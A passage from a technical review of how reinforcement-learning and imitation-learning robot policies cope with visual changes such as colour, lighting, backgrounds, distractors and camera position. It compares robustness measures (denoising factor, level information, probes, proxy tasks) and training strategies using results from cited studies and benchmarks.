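Higher factors generally went with higher returns. SimSR had the highest returns and factors in most tasks with numerical observations. As noise increased, the methods that performed well kept their returns and factors fairly steady. Adding layer normalisation, which rescales a layer's activations to a standard size, also tended to raise both. With it, DeepMDP's return on a hard finger-turning task rose from 168 to 926 out of 1,000, but there were exceptions. For example, SAC's return on a running task fell from 635 to 535.

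This agreement between rankings does not show that a higher factor causes a higher return. SimSR also predicts its own next representation, and its returns fell considerably when the team removed this prediction. A loss that helps the agent model its task could raise the factor and the return independently. Returns are also a weak test of invariance when grey videos play behind the robot, the usual setting in earlier studies of behavioural metrics. Luo and colleagues found this setting hardly more difficult for SAC and DeepMDP than a clean background, so an agent can score well there without an unusually invariant encoder. Random noise in every background pixel was much harder, as were still backgrounds that the agent had not seen in training.

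To isolate the metric loss's contribution, the team trained a second encoder with that loss alone. A SAC agent with a separate encoder chose all the actions, so every metric method learned from data collected in the same way. The isolated encoders removed some noise, but less than an encoder trained only to predict its own next representation. Adding a metric loss to that prediction loss generally did not raise the factor. MICo's factor stayed especially low, as expected from its theory, because MICo can assign a nonzero distance to two images of the same task state.

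This is the fairest comparison of factors in the study, but it cannot show whether they predict behaviour, because the isolated encoder does not influence the agent. It also covers only six tasks, all with numerical observations and the same kind of noise in training and testing. MICo did well in the image tasks with coloured video backgrounds despite its low isolated factor. The result weakens the claim that metric losses are the source of denoising, but it does not establish how much denoising a camera-based agent needs.

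### Information about the training level

A network can also fail to generalise by memorising its training environments. Garcin, McInroe and colleagues (2025), in *Studying the Interplay Between the Actor and Critic Representations in Reinforcement Learning*, measured how much a network's features reveal about the level the agent is in. A level is one instance of an environment, with a layout and appearance that stay fixed for the whole episode. Their measure is the mutual information between the features Z and the level L,

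I(Z;L) = Σ p(z, l) ln [ p(z, l) / (p(z) p(l)) ],

where the sum runs over all combinations of features and levels, and becomes an integral for continuous features. It is 0 if the features are equally likely in every level. With two equally common levels, it is ln 2 = 0.69 if the features always identify the level, and 0.13 if they point to the right one 75% of the time.

Garcin and colleagues use this quantity to bound the generalisation error, the difference between the agent's average return on its training levels and on all possible levels:

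error ≤ √( 2D² · I(Z;L) / |L| ).

Here Z stands for the features that the policy uses, |L| is the number of training levels, and D is a constant chosen so that expected returns lie between −D/2 and D/2. With 200 levels and returns between −5 and 5, features that identify every level have I = ln 200 = 5.3, and the agent could lose up to 2.3 points on new levels. If I is 0.5, it could lose at most 0.71 points. Using four times as many levels halves the bound if I stays the same.

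I = 0 guarantees no generalisation error, but even a perfect policy often cannot reach it. Garcin and colleagues give the example of an agent that inspects parts on an assembly line and accepts or rejects each one. The most compact features for its policy have only two values, "accept" and "reject". Suppose that 10% of the parts are defective in one level and 40% in another, and that the two levels are equally common. Seeing "reject" then makes the second level four times as likely as the first. The features therefore contain 0.06 units of information about the level, even though they encode only the correct action. In general, I stays above 0 whenever images reveal something about the level and some feature value is more common in one level than overall.

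Many agents compute their policy and their value estimate from the same features. Garcin and colleagues compared this design with separate encoders for the two, in agents trained with proximal policy optimisation on Procgen, a set of video games with automatically generated levels. Using separate encoders lowered I(Z;L) by 20% in the policy's features and raised it by 35% in the value estimate's. The policy and the value estimate depend on different information. On the assembly line, the decision to reject a part depends only on that part, while the expected return also depends on how many parts remain, which differs between levels.

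A 20% reduction in I lowers the bound by 11%. Cobbe et al. and Raileanu and Fergus had already found that separate networks generalise better, so the measure and the behaviour change in the same direction. The policy also benefited from training methods that favour information common to all levels, and this mattered more than which quantity a method targeted. But separating the networks also increased the information about future rewards in the policy's features by 37%, among other changes, and this may account for some of the improvement.

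These findings affect how to interpret the robot arms' scores. Dai's agents use the same layers to estimate value and to choose actions, so a layer may separate visual conditions in a way that helps estimate value but doesn't affect which action the agent chooses.

I(Z;L) has two major limitations as a predictor of visual robustness. First, a level combines nuisance and content, so the measure does not distinguish features that encode the wallpaper from features that encode a legitimate difference in layout. Second, the bound covers only new levels from the training distribution. An agent that has never been in dim light could have features with I = 0 and still fail when someone switches off a lamp. A collapsed encoder would also reach I = 0.

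### Reading the visual condition with a probe

For an activation vector z, a linear probe for the visual condition predicts the condition k with the highest value of

w_k · z + b_k,

where researchers fit the weights w_k and constants b_k to labelled examples. Accuracy near chance means that the condition is not linearly readable. The word "linearly" is important. Suppose a feature is 0 for a grey table and either −1 or +1, equally often, for a green one. With equal numbers of both tables, a linear probe on this feature classifies at most 75% of images correctly, but a network that squares the feature can identify the colour every time.

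Kim, Kim and colleagues used such probes in *Disentangling Spurious Correlations in Vision-Language-Action Models via Predicting Domain-Invariant Latent Lookahead* (September 2026) to check a training method called DILL. In the first stage, the team alters robot videos by changing the viewpoint, scene, camera characteristics or image quality. One encoder learns to match different versions of the same clip, and a second learns to match different clips that share the same alteration. In the second stage, the robot's policy learns to predict the first encoder's output for the next few moments. A penalty discourages overlap between the policy's other features and the second encoder's output.

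The probes predicted viewpoint, lighting and sensor noise from the features passed to the part of the model that produces movements. The table compares the base model, trained only to imitate demonstrations, with the version trained with DILL. All figures are percentages.

| Measurement | Base model | DILL |
|---|---|---|
| Probe accuracy (chance is 21.7) | 64.4 | 25.4 |
| Real robot, ordinary scenes | 84.1 | 88.9 |
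| Real robot, kinds of change used to train the encoders | 48.3 | 83.8 |
| Real robot, other kinds of change | 64.0 | 82.0 |
| Simulator, tasks seen from an unusual side | 0 | 58 |

For the last test, the team trained the models on one group of tasks viewed only from the left and another viewed only from the right, then swapped the views. The base model never completed the task it was given. In 73% of trials it carried out a task from the other group, which training had shown from that viewpoint, so it was evidently using viewpoint as a clue to the task. The model trained with DILL made this mistake in 5% of trials.

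Probe accuracy and robustness therefore changed together, and the improvement extended to cast shadows, moving backgrounds and foreground clutter, none of which the encoders had trained on. But the probes covered only two models, which also differed in their training data and in whether they predicted the future. Another version of the base model, trained on DILL's altered videos without the new losses, averaged 38.2% across four kinds of visual change in the simulated LIBERO-Plus tests. DILL averaged 69.1%, though the two did about equally well in unaltered scenes. The altered videos alone therefore cannot explain DILL's robustness. There is no probe result for this third model, so it is unclear whether probe accuracy would have ranked all three correctly.

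Low probe accuracy also does not guarantee robustness to changes that the probes did not cover. DILL's success rate fell from 81.6% to 2.9% when LIBERO-Plus varied the written instructions, and to 21.4% when it varied the robot's starting position. An older model, OpenVLA-OFT, did better under both changes, and also under new backgrounds and lighting.

Kim and colleagues checked the same features with cosine similarity, a measure similar to the denoising factor that is 1 when two vectors point in the same direction. In the base model, the similarity was 0.52 for two clips with the same movements and different visuals, and 0.70 for two clips with different movements and the same visuals. After training with DILL, the figures were 0.94 and 0.55. The base model's features thus grouped clips more by appearance than by task, and DILL reversed this. Clips with the same visuals still had somewhat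 similar features, so DILL reduced the influence of appearance without removing it.

### Encoded information that does not control the action

A successful probe shows that information is present, but the policy may not act on it. In *Encoded but Not in Control*, Jiang, Cao and colleagues (2026) demonstrated a wide gap between the information present in robot policies that follow written instructions and the information those policies act on. They kept each scene the same and changed the instruction to name a different object that was visible and within reach.

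In simulation, the four policies tested went for the object named in the original instruction in 86.5% to 98.3% of trials, and for the newly named object in at most 13%. Two of the policies gave similar results on real robots. Yet linear probes on those two policies identified the newly named object almost perfectly from the features of the instruction.

Instructions did affect the policies' movements. Replacing the whole instruction with a random sentence cut one policy's success from 98.0% to 11.7% on a set of tasks with varied goals. But the effect was usually too weak to override the link between a familiar scene and the object the robot had always picked up there. By one measure, based on the network's attention weights, instructions contributed between about 2% and 28% of the input to the part that generates actions, depending on the policy and the tasks. Fine-tuning on robot data had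 also made the features vary more with the scene and less with the named object. Jiang and colleagues did not test whether the instructions' share of the input or the change in features caused the failures.

Their study concerns the target of an instruction, which is content, but the same caution applies to probes for a nuisance such as table colour. The probe's position also matters. Jiang's probes read features computed from the words of the instruction, so it is unsurprising that they could recover the object's name. Kim's probes read the last features before the movement, after which less processing remains that could remove a nuisance. But the network that turns those features into movements is nonlinear and could use information that a linear probe misses.

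### A simple task as a forecast

In the largest test of whether a measure predicts behaviour, Träuble, Dittadi and colleagues (2022) took a different approach and checked whether a small network could still locate objects after the visuals changed. In the title of their paper, *The Role of Pretrained Representations for the OOD Generalization of RL Agents*, "OOD" stands for out of distribution, meaning unlike the training data.

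Their robot is a three-jointed finger that reaches for or pushes a cube in a bowl-shaped arena. The team trained 240 variational autoencoders, the type of encoder DARLA used, on simulated images with cubes in eight colours. Each encoder compressed an image into ten numbers. They then froze the encoders and trained 11,520 policies on top of them, using only four of the colours.

The forecast came from a much simpler task. For each encoder, the team trained small two-layer networks to predict the joint angles and the cube's position and rotation from the ten numbers. These networks learned from images with some colours, and the team tested them on images with others. The generalisation score is the negative of the average error:

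GS = −average over factors of |predicted value − true value|, on images with changed visuals.

The average leaves out the factor that changed, such as colour. Suppose two encoders each let a network locate a cube to within 1 cm in familiar colours. When the cube is an unfamiliar purple, the error grows to 2 cm with the first encoder and 9 cm with the second. The encoders would do equally well in a test on familiar images, but the first has the better generalisation score. Training a policy to reach the cube takes about 1,000 times as much computation as finding this score, and training one to push it takes about 10,000 times as much.

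Träuble and colleagues evaluated the policies in two main situations. In the milder one, the cube had a colour that the encoder had been trained on but the policy had not. Many measures predicted how well the policies did in this situation. Encoders that reconstructed familiar images accurately, or allowed accurate predictions from them, tended to support better policies, and policies that earned more reward in training also earned more with the new colours.

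In the harder situation, the colour was new to the encoder as well. Measurements on familiar images were unreliable, and reward in training no longer predicted reward in the test. The generalisation score, measured on images with the same kind of change, still predicted it, and the correlation was stronger than in the milder case. This correlation came mostly from predictions of the cube's position and rotation. The policies received the joint angles directly and needed the encoder for information about the cube, so an overall score could hide a failure on the one factor that mattered.

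Policies whose encoders had high generalisation scores on real images also tended to do best on the real robot. The team tested 960 policies on it with a red cube, without further training. They then chose 50 policies with high-scoring encoders and tested them with green and blue cubes. About 80% of these policies brought the finger to within 5 cm of the cube.

Disentanglement was a much worse predictor. In the reaching task, it was weakly associated with success in colours from the encoder's training data, and not at all with success in new colours. The weak association disappeared when the researchers compared encoders that allowed equally accurate predictions of the factors. Encoders with well-separated factors tend to carry more usable information, and this information, rather than the separation itself, apparently helped the agents. This might also explain the correlation of 0.6 that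 Higgins and colleagues found for DARLA. Träuble and colleagues also gave policies an incentive to use few of the ten numbers, which should make separated factors more useful. This improved robustness overall, but disentanglement still had no clear benefit.

The proxy task probably predicts behaviour well because it does not require strict invariance. A new colour may change an encoder's output a lot, but the score stays high as long as a network trained on other colours can still read the cube's position from that output. A policy faces the same problem, and in this study it was also a small network on top of the same frozen features, so the proxy resembled it closely. Agents like Dai's, which train every layer on the task, are a harder case. Researchers could attach the same small networks to one of these agents' layers, but the study did not test whether the proxy score would still predict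 behaviour.

Engineers also have to anticipate the change to use this method, because they need at least a few images that show it. The score for new simulated colours came from images with new simulated colours, and the best predictor for the real robot came from labelled real images. The score also cannot distinguish between policies that share an encoder. The team trained 10 or 20 policies on each encoder, and differences between those policies have to come from something other than the features.

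### Choosing a measure

The proxy task has the strongest evidence as a predictor, because that evidence covers 240 encoders and includes a real robot. The other measures are supported by rankings of a few methods, a theoretical bound or a comparison of two models. The most reliable way to choose between two finished agents is still to test them under the visual change they need to handle. The internal measures are more useful for narrowing down many candidates or finding out why an agent failed.

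| Measure | What it needs | What it detects | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entanglement score with visual conditions as labels | Images from each condition, ideally of the same situations | Whether a layer groups images by appearance | Lost content, the size of shifts, and whether the policy uses what remains |
| Denoising factor | A simulator that can redraw the same task state with new visuals | How far new visuals move the features, compared with switching to another image | Loss of part of the content, and nuisance shifts that the policy ignores |
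| Information about the level, I(Z;L) | Many training levels and a record of which level each image came from | Features that would allow the agent to memorise its levels | The difference between nuisance and content, and kinds of change absent from training |
| Linear probe for the visual condition | Labelled examples of each condition | Whether a linear classifier can read the condition from a layer | Nonlinear traces, unlabelled nuisances, and whether the information affects the action |
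| Proxy task under changed visuals | A few images with the expected change, labelled with object positions | Whether task-relevant content stays readable after the change | Changes that nobody anticipated, and differences between policies that share an encoder |

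## How the strategies compare in robustness and cost

Few experiments test randomisation, augmentation, invariance losses and pretrained features on the same agent. Researchers usually compare augmentation methods with one another, and randomised agents with agents trained on plain visuals. Much of the recent work on real robots uses imitation learning, in which a policy copies demonstrated movements. A demonstration supplies the correct action for every altered image, whereas a reinforcement learning agent must learn it from rewards, so results from imitation may not apply to reinforcement learning. The difference may matter less for large pretrained models. Peng and colleagues cite earlier work in which fine-tuning by imitation and by reinforcement learning gave similar results on visual tests.

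Results also depend on what changes in the scene. *KAGE-Bench* (2026) trained agents with proximal policy optimisation and changed one aspect of the visuals in each test. The gap between training and test success averaged 21% when the agent's own appearance changed, 31% with distracting objects, 53% with new backgrounds and 87% under image filters. A method can therefore rank first because the benchmark happens to include the changes that the method handles well.

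### Colour and texture

The DMControl Generalization Benchmark has five simulated tasks, such as swinging up a pole and making a two-legged body walk. Agents train for 500,000 steps in one unchanging scene. One test then randomises the colours of the agent's body, the ground and the background, and two others play natural videos behind the agent. The table shows average returns over the five tasks, out of a possible 1,000, calculated from the per-task results in *Task-Relevant Representation Decoupling for Visual Reinforcement Learning Generalization* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2026).

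| Method | Main idea | Random colours | Easy videos | Hard videos |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DrQ | Small image shifts | 603 | 578 | 129 |
| SODA | Strong augmentation in a separate task | 826 | 807 | 428 |
| SVEA | Strong augmentation with clean targets | 889 | 848 | 470 |
| PIE-G | Encoder pretrained on photographs | 896 | 835 | 680 |
| SGQN | Learned masks that exclude irrelevant pixels | 845 | 897 | 748 |
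| T2RD | Separate content and style features, two augmentations | 924 | 900 | 703 |

Under random colours, DrQ scores more than 200 points below each of the other five methods, which are within 100 points of one another. Preparing agents strongly for new colours clearly helps, but the choice of method matters much less. None of the agents in the benchmark results was trained with domain randomisation.

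Wang and colleagues' method, T2RD, splits an image's features into content and style and gives the policy only the content. During training, the content features must stay the same when the image is altered and predict the next moment's content. T2RD had the best score in 9 of the 15 combinations of task and test, but it trained on a mixture of photograph overlays and random convolution, while most of its rivals used a single augmentation. Under random colours, T2RD with overlays alone scored 882 at finger spinning and 751 at the pole task, while SVEA, also with overlays, scored 972 and 832. The wider augmentation therefore accounts for much of T2RD's lead.

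The methods differ more on a simulated robot arm. The same team tested agents in four scenes with new colours or textures. In a reaching task, the average return was −31 for soft actor-critic (SAC), −39 for SODA, −10 for SVEA and 24 for T2RD. SODA did no better than SAC, the standard algorithm, on this task, which requires finding a small red target, though it had done well under random colours in the control tasks.

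RL-ViGen is a harder benchmark because its tests change texture, colour and brightness together. Pham and colleagues trained agents on four manipulation tasks for a million frames each, then measured the share of training return each agent kept in the tests.

| Method | Easy tests | Medium tests | Hard tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| DrQ-v2 | 67% | 29% | 27% |
| SVEA | 83% | 23% | 24% |
| DeGuV | 87% | 80% | 80% |

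SVEA's advantage over DrQ-v2, an updated version of DrQ, disappeared in the medium and hard tests. Training on images altered with overlaid photographs and shifts in contrast and hue evidently did not prepare it for scenes in which every surface and light looked different. DeGuV kept most of its return, but it also had a depth camera, which changes in surface appearance and lighting do not affect. Its result is therefore strong evidence for adding a depth sensor but weaker evidence for its training method.

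The most systematic recent test of randomisation comes from imitation learning. *A Study on Enhancing the Generalization Ability of Visuomotor Policies* (Hanwen Wang, 2025) trained policies on six simulated tasks, such as stacking blocks and threading a needle-like part. Each policy's training data varied one factor: the camera's position, the colour of the light, the table's texture or the table's height. The results table shows average success rates in percent.

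| Test condition | No added variation | Varied camera | Varied lighting | Varied texture | Varied height |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New camera positions | 25 | 77 | 24 | 28 | 16 |
| New lighting | 56 | 28 | 76 | 45 | 63 |
| New table textures | 12 | 8 | 16 | 75 | 18 |
| New table heights | 50 | 17 | 53 | 39 | 73 |

Randomising a factor during training greatly improved success when that factor changed in the test. New textures lowered the unrandomised policy's success the most, and training on varied textures raised success from 12% to 75%. However, these figures are close to a best case because the test changes closely resemble the training changes.

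The figures give little support for Hanwen Wang's conclusion that the factors reinforce one another. When policies trained on one factor were tested on another, success fell in seven of the twelve cases and never rose by more than 7 percentage points. Varying the camera halved success under new lighting. One possible reason is that a policy trained on 100 camera positions learns less about each one from the same amount of data. In practice, these results favour varying every factor that is likely to change.

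The study also includes one reinforcement learning experiment, in which a low-cost real arm had to grasp a cube. A policy trained on plain simulated visuals succeeded in 28% of trials. Varying the camera, lighting, cube colour and table height during training raised success to 44%. This is one of the few direct tests of randomisation on a real robot, but it does not separate the effect of the visual changes from that of table height.

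Direct comparisons between randomisation and augmentation are even rarer. Hansen and Wang's cube-pushing results favour SODA with overlays, but five runs on one task are too few to establish which approach is better.

Invariance losses can be compared more fairly with randomisation because Peng and colleagues added theirs to training that already varied the table's texture. Both models still improved on unseen textures.

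### Distracting objects

A distractor covers only part of the image, but it may resemble the target. Dai's randomised Jaco agent coped well with distractors it had not seen in training, provided it had proprioception. However, its success with a red cube depended heavily on the cube's position.

Peng and colleagues tested larger numbers of objects, half of which were new to the agent. With eight distractors, standard reinforcement learning succeeded in 56% of trials with OpenVLA and 21% with π0.5. Their two losses raised these rates to 72% and 33%. Training had already included distractors, so the test only measures tolerance of additional clutter.

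The best figures for augmentation come from imitation learning. Zhuang, Wang and colleagues (2024) propose a method called RoboSaGA in *Enhancing Visual Domain Robustness in Behaviour Cloning via Saliency-Guided Augmentation*. The method estimates how strongly each pixel affects the encoder's features, then blends an unrelated image strongly into pixels with little effect and lightly into the rest. This lets it alter the background heavily without hiding the object the robot has to grasp.

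The team compared augmentations on four simulated tasks with three kinds of policy. The table shows how far, in percentage points, each method's success rate fell below that of a policy trained with random cropping and tested in familiar scenes. Every method in the table also used random cropping.

| Change in the scene | Cropping only | Colour jitter | SODA | Random overlay | RoboSaGA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
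| Lighting | 39 | 10 | 5 | 2 | 1 |
| Lighting and shadows | 56 | 33 | 8 | 9 | 5 |
| Background and surfaces | 72 | 64 | 35 | 26 | 19 |
| Distracting objects | 48 | 46 | 20 | 22 | 10 |

Colour jitter, which varies brightness, contrast, saturation and hue, hardly helped with distractors. Overlays, which blended photographs and synthetic patterns into the training images, more than halved the performance loss. The tests placed new objects in the scene, so the benefit extended beyond the exact changes used in training.

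A further experiment with one kind of policy shows why RoboSaGA does better. Replacing the unimportant pixels entirely reduced the loss from distractors to 6 points but left a loss of 55 points with new backgrounds. Blending a photograph evenly over the whole image gave losses of 31 points with distractors and 21 with new backgrounds. RoboSaGA, which alters every pixel but to different degrees, gave losses of 6 and 13. However, its estimates of which pixels are important do not always match human judgement. For example, while the robot was lifting a nut, the pixels rated important were no longer on the nut.

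When a real robot had to put a toy in a cup, distractors reduced its success rate by 57 percentage points with cropping alone, 10 with overlays and 3 with RoboSaGA. Each policy had only 20 trials per condition, so the difference between overlays and RoboSaGA could be due to chance.

These results also bear on whether an explicit invariance loss is worthwhile. *A Survey of State Representation Learning for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) calls training on altered images implicit regularisation, and adding a term that penalises different outputs explicit regularisation. In the imitation tests, the explicit method, SODA, did slightly worse on average than training the policy directly on overlaid images, although it had done much better in reinforcement learning. The difference is probably because imitation has fixed action labels, so altered images cannot destabilise the training targets.

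### Lighting

Simple lighting changes are the easiest to prepare for with augmentation, because editing an image can imitate a change in overall brightness or colour. In Zhuang and colleagues' tests, colour jitter reduced the loss from 39 points to 10, and overlays reduced it to 2. Shadows are harder because they change only parts of the image, and with colour jitter the loss was still 33 points.

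Randomising the lights raised success from 56% to 76% in Hanwen Wang's imitation study. The training and test scenes were both dim, with each colour channel of the light at no more than half strength. The humanoid projects described earlier found larger gains, also under kinds of lighting covered in training.

Reinforcement learning agents without such preparation can fail almost completely. *KAGE-Bench* found a gap of 95.5% between success in training and success in a test with four lights. The losses that Peng and colleagues added improved π0.5's performance under new lighting, but it still failed in almost half of its trials. These experiments used different robots, tasks and lights, so they cannot show whether randomised lights work better than altered images.

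### Moving backgrounds

In the DMControl benchmark, the methods' returns differ much more when videos play behind the agent than when colours change. In the hard video test, average returns range from 129 for DrQ to 748 for SGQN. PIE-G, which uses a pretrained encoder, also did well, with 680 compared with SVEA's 470. The two systems may differ in other ways, so this gap may not be due to pretraining alone.

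T2RD scored highest on three of the five hard video tasks but had a lower average than SGQN, mainly because it scored 444 on the walking task, compared with SGQN's 739. The choice between them therefore depends on whether an engineer cares more about performance on the worst task or the number of tasks won.

Overlays have an advantage on the video tests because they blend in photographs from a collection of ten million scenes, and the test videos also show natural scenes. To measure this advantage, Wang and colleagues trained SVEA with each augmentation separately. Averaged over the five tasks, overlays scored 848 with easy videos and random convolution scored 687. Under random colours, overlays scored 889 and random convolution scored 895. Wang and colleagues describe a bias towards overlays on videos and towards random convolution on colours, but only the bias towards overlays is large.

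Mixing the two augmentations worked better than overlays alone, so an augmentation's resemblance to the test is not the only thing that matters. On hard videos, the mixture raised SVEA's score from 335 to 650 at finger spinning and from 393 to 592 at the pole task. T2RD scored 833 and 725 with the same mixture, so about 60% of its lead in these tasks over SVEA with overlays alone came from the augmentation. But the mixture lowered SGQN's score at finger spinning from 822 to 746.

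Domain randomisation has no comparable recent result. Hansen and Wang's cube-pushing task included video backgrounds, but the randomised agents had trained only on random colours and the SODA agents on photographs, so the test favoured SODA. A fair comparison would also play videos in the randomised simulator. In *KAGE-Bench*, success fell less on new backgrounds when agents had trained with more varied ones, which suggests that adding videos would help.

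### Camera position

Image augmentation is least useful when the camera moves. Shifting or recolouring an image cannot reveal the far side of an object or change which parts of the scene are hidden, so agents need images from other viewpoints.

In Hanwen Wang's study, randomising the camera raised success at new camera positions from 25% to 77%. The training positions covered part of a sphere around the robot, and the test positions came from the same region. The invariance loss that Peng and colleagues used helped only at camera angles outside the training range. At 24 degrees, just outside that range, it raised success from 28% to 38%.

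Yang, Finn and Sadigh (2025), in *Invariance Co-training for Robot Visual Generalization*, combined several strategies for imitation learning on real robots. They trained policies on demonstrations and on real and simulated still scenes that showed the same situation from different cameras, in different light or with different clutter. They added a contrastive loss, as DeGuV does, and other losses that trained the encoder to locate objects and estimate how the camera had moved between two views.

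With 20 trials per method, the combination raised average success across new viewpoints, lighting and distractors by about 40% over ordinary imitation, and by 18% over adding images from generative models. The generative models could rotate the view by about 30 degrees but failed at larger angles.

Another of their experiments shows that the losses improved success beyond what the extra data achieved. Adding a large collection of robot recordings to ordinary imitation left success from new viewpoints at about 20% to 30%. Training on the same collection with the invariance method raised it to 60% on one task and 70% on another. A contrastive loss alone would have been much less effective, since including the losses for locating objects and cameras raised success by 25 percentage points with new viewpoints and 32.5 with distractors.

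Handling viewpoint changes also required a lot of data. With ten variants of each scene, increasing the number of scenes from 100 to 10,000 raised success from 27% to 43%. That is a small gain for a hundred times as many scenes, even though still images are easier to collect than demonstrations.

### What randomisation costs

Randomisation needs new experience because the agent has to act in each simulated scene, whereas augmentation can alter a stored image many times. Lin, Rojas and Au (2025), in *Multi-Group Equivariant Augmentation for Reinforcement Learning in Robot Manipulation*, draw the same contrast between their own augmentation, which reuses recorded data, and randomisation, which collects more. It is hard to say in general how much more experience randomisation needs. Dai's randomised arms trained for up to 20 million steps and the DMControl agents for 500,000, but the tasks and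 algorithms differed too much for the ratio to be informative.

The computation needed also depends on which attributes vary. Güitta-López, Boal and López-López (2026), in *Evaluating the Perception, Understanding, and Forgetting of Progressive Neural Networks*, describe randomising many attributes at once as computationally demanding. In their earlier work on a reaching arm, randomising only the camera's pose improved the agent considerably with the same amount of training. But leaving out a factor can hurt performance. In the 2026 study, visual changes that the team chose to be difficult reduced performance by up to 50.3%.

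If the randomisation range is too wide, the agent may not learn at all, as happened to Slaoui's randomised agents in CarRacing. If it is too narrow, the agent fails on the real robot. Finding a suitable range takes people's time as well as computation. *Solving Rubik's Cube with a Robot Hand* (2019) reports that the team's previous robot-hand project needed extensive manual tuning, in which they repeatedly changed the simulator and tested on the robot.

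Engineers also need an editable simulator. Invariance losses often need one too, as Peng's do. Yang's method can use a simpler one, because its scenes are still and the simulator does not have to model how objects move. *ReShoot* does not need a simulator because it edits recordings with generative models. It used 1,000 re-rendered episodes, one variation of each, alongside 1,693 recorded ones.

Augmentation can also slow training. In RoboSaGA, computing the importance estimates takes about 1.5 times as long as the training itself. Storing and reusing old estimates cut the time to alter each batch from 0.70 to 0.22 seconds, with no clear loss of success. Plain overlays provide most of the benefit without this computation.

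All of these strategies still require anticipating what will change. The poor transfer between factors in Hanwen Wang's study shows how much harm an omission can do, although Peng's result with lighting shows that some robustness can carry over to a change nobody prepared for.

### Making randomisation cheaper

The Rubik's Cube project widened each randomisation range automatically as the agent improved, but engineers still decide which properties the simulator can vary.

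*Active Domain Randomization* (2019) instead changes how training chooses scenes within the ranges. Ordinary randomisation picks them uniformly, so it may spend much of its time on scenes the agent already handles. As *Curriculum in Gradient-Based Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (2020) describes it, the active method works roughly as follows:

1. A group of learned samplers proposes simulator settings.
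2. The agent acts in a proposed environment and in a fixed reference environment.
3. A classifier tries to tell the two sets of trajectories apart.
4. The samplers learn to propose settings where this is easy, while a further term keeps their proposals different from one another.

Applied to visuals, active randomisation would concentrate training on colours that still change the agent's behaviour. If the agent moves identically at a green and a grey table, the classifier cannot distinguish the two, and the samplers shift to other colours. The 2020 paper reports that active randomisation outperformed many existing methods on robotic benchmarks. One risk is that training could also concentrate on scenes that change behaviour because they make the task impossible, such as a red table that hides a red ball.

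A third remedy is to train perception before the policy. *Pre-training of Deep RL Agents for Improved Learning under Domain Randomization* (2021) first trains an encoder on randomised images without rewards, then trains the policy with reinforcement learning. The encoder therefore learns to handle the visual variation before reinforcement learning, which is less stable, begins. Learning was much faster, and the policy transferred better to a real robot without further training. This remedy addresses the problem in CarRacing most directly, because the agent no longer has to learn both the task and the irrelevance of colour from the same rewards. Researchers still have to choose the right variations.

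If an unexpected change appears after training, the agent can also adapt. Güitta-López and colleagues used progressive neural networks, in which a trained network stays frozen while a smaller one learns the new setting using the frozen network's features. Visual differences between the settings still affected learning time and accuracy. In two of the three new settings, the adapted agent partly forgot the original task. Adaptation is therefore a fallback for settings where the robot can safely practise.

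### The strategies compared

The table combines these results with the evidence from earlier sections. Several of the strongest systems combine strategies from more than one row. Peng's system adds invariance losses to randomised scenes, T2RD separates features under mixed augmentation, and Yang's system adds object and camera labels to a contrastive loss.

| Strategy | What it assumes | What it handles | Where it fails | What it costs |
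|---|---|---|---|---|
| Domain randomisation | A simulator with editable visuals | Most changes within its ranges, including lights and cameras | Factors left out of training, and ranges too wide to learn from | More simulated experience, and effort to choose the ranges |
| Strong image augmentation | Edits that leave the correct action unchanged | New colours, simple lighting changes and video backgrounds | New viewpoints, and several large changes at once | Slower or less stable reinforcement learning |
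| Invariance losses | Pairs of images that show the same task state | Textures, clutter and camera angles slightly beyond training | Pairs that hide something the task needs | Making the pairs, and extra computation in training |
| Behavioural metrics | Rewards that distinguish the important states | In principle, nuisances that nobody listed | Sparse rewards, and states that earn the same reward but need different actions | Learning the distances, often for little gain |
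| Separated factors | Factors that training can tell apart | Changes in one factor, without disturbing the others | Correlated factors, unless the method allows for them | Extra networks and longer training |
| Pretrained encoder | Pretraining images that cover similar appearances | Varied backgrounds, if training preserves the features | Precise movements when frozen, and new scenes after careless fine-tuning | A larger, slower model |
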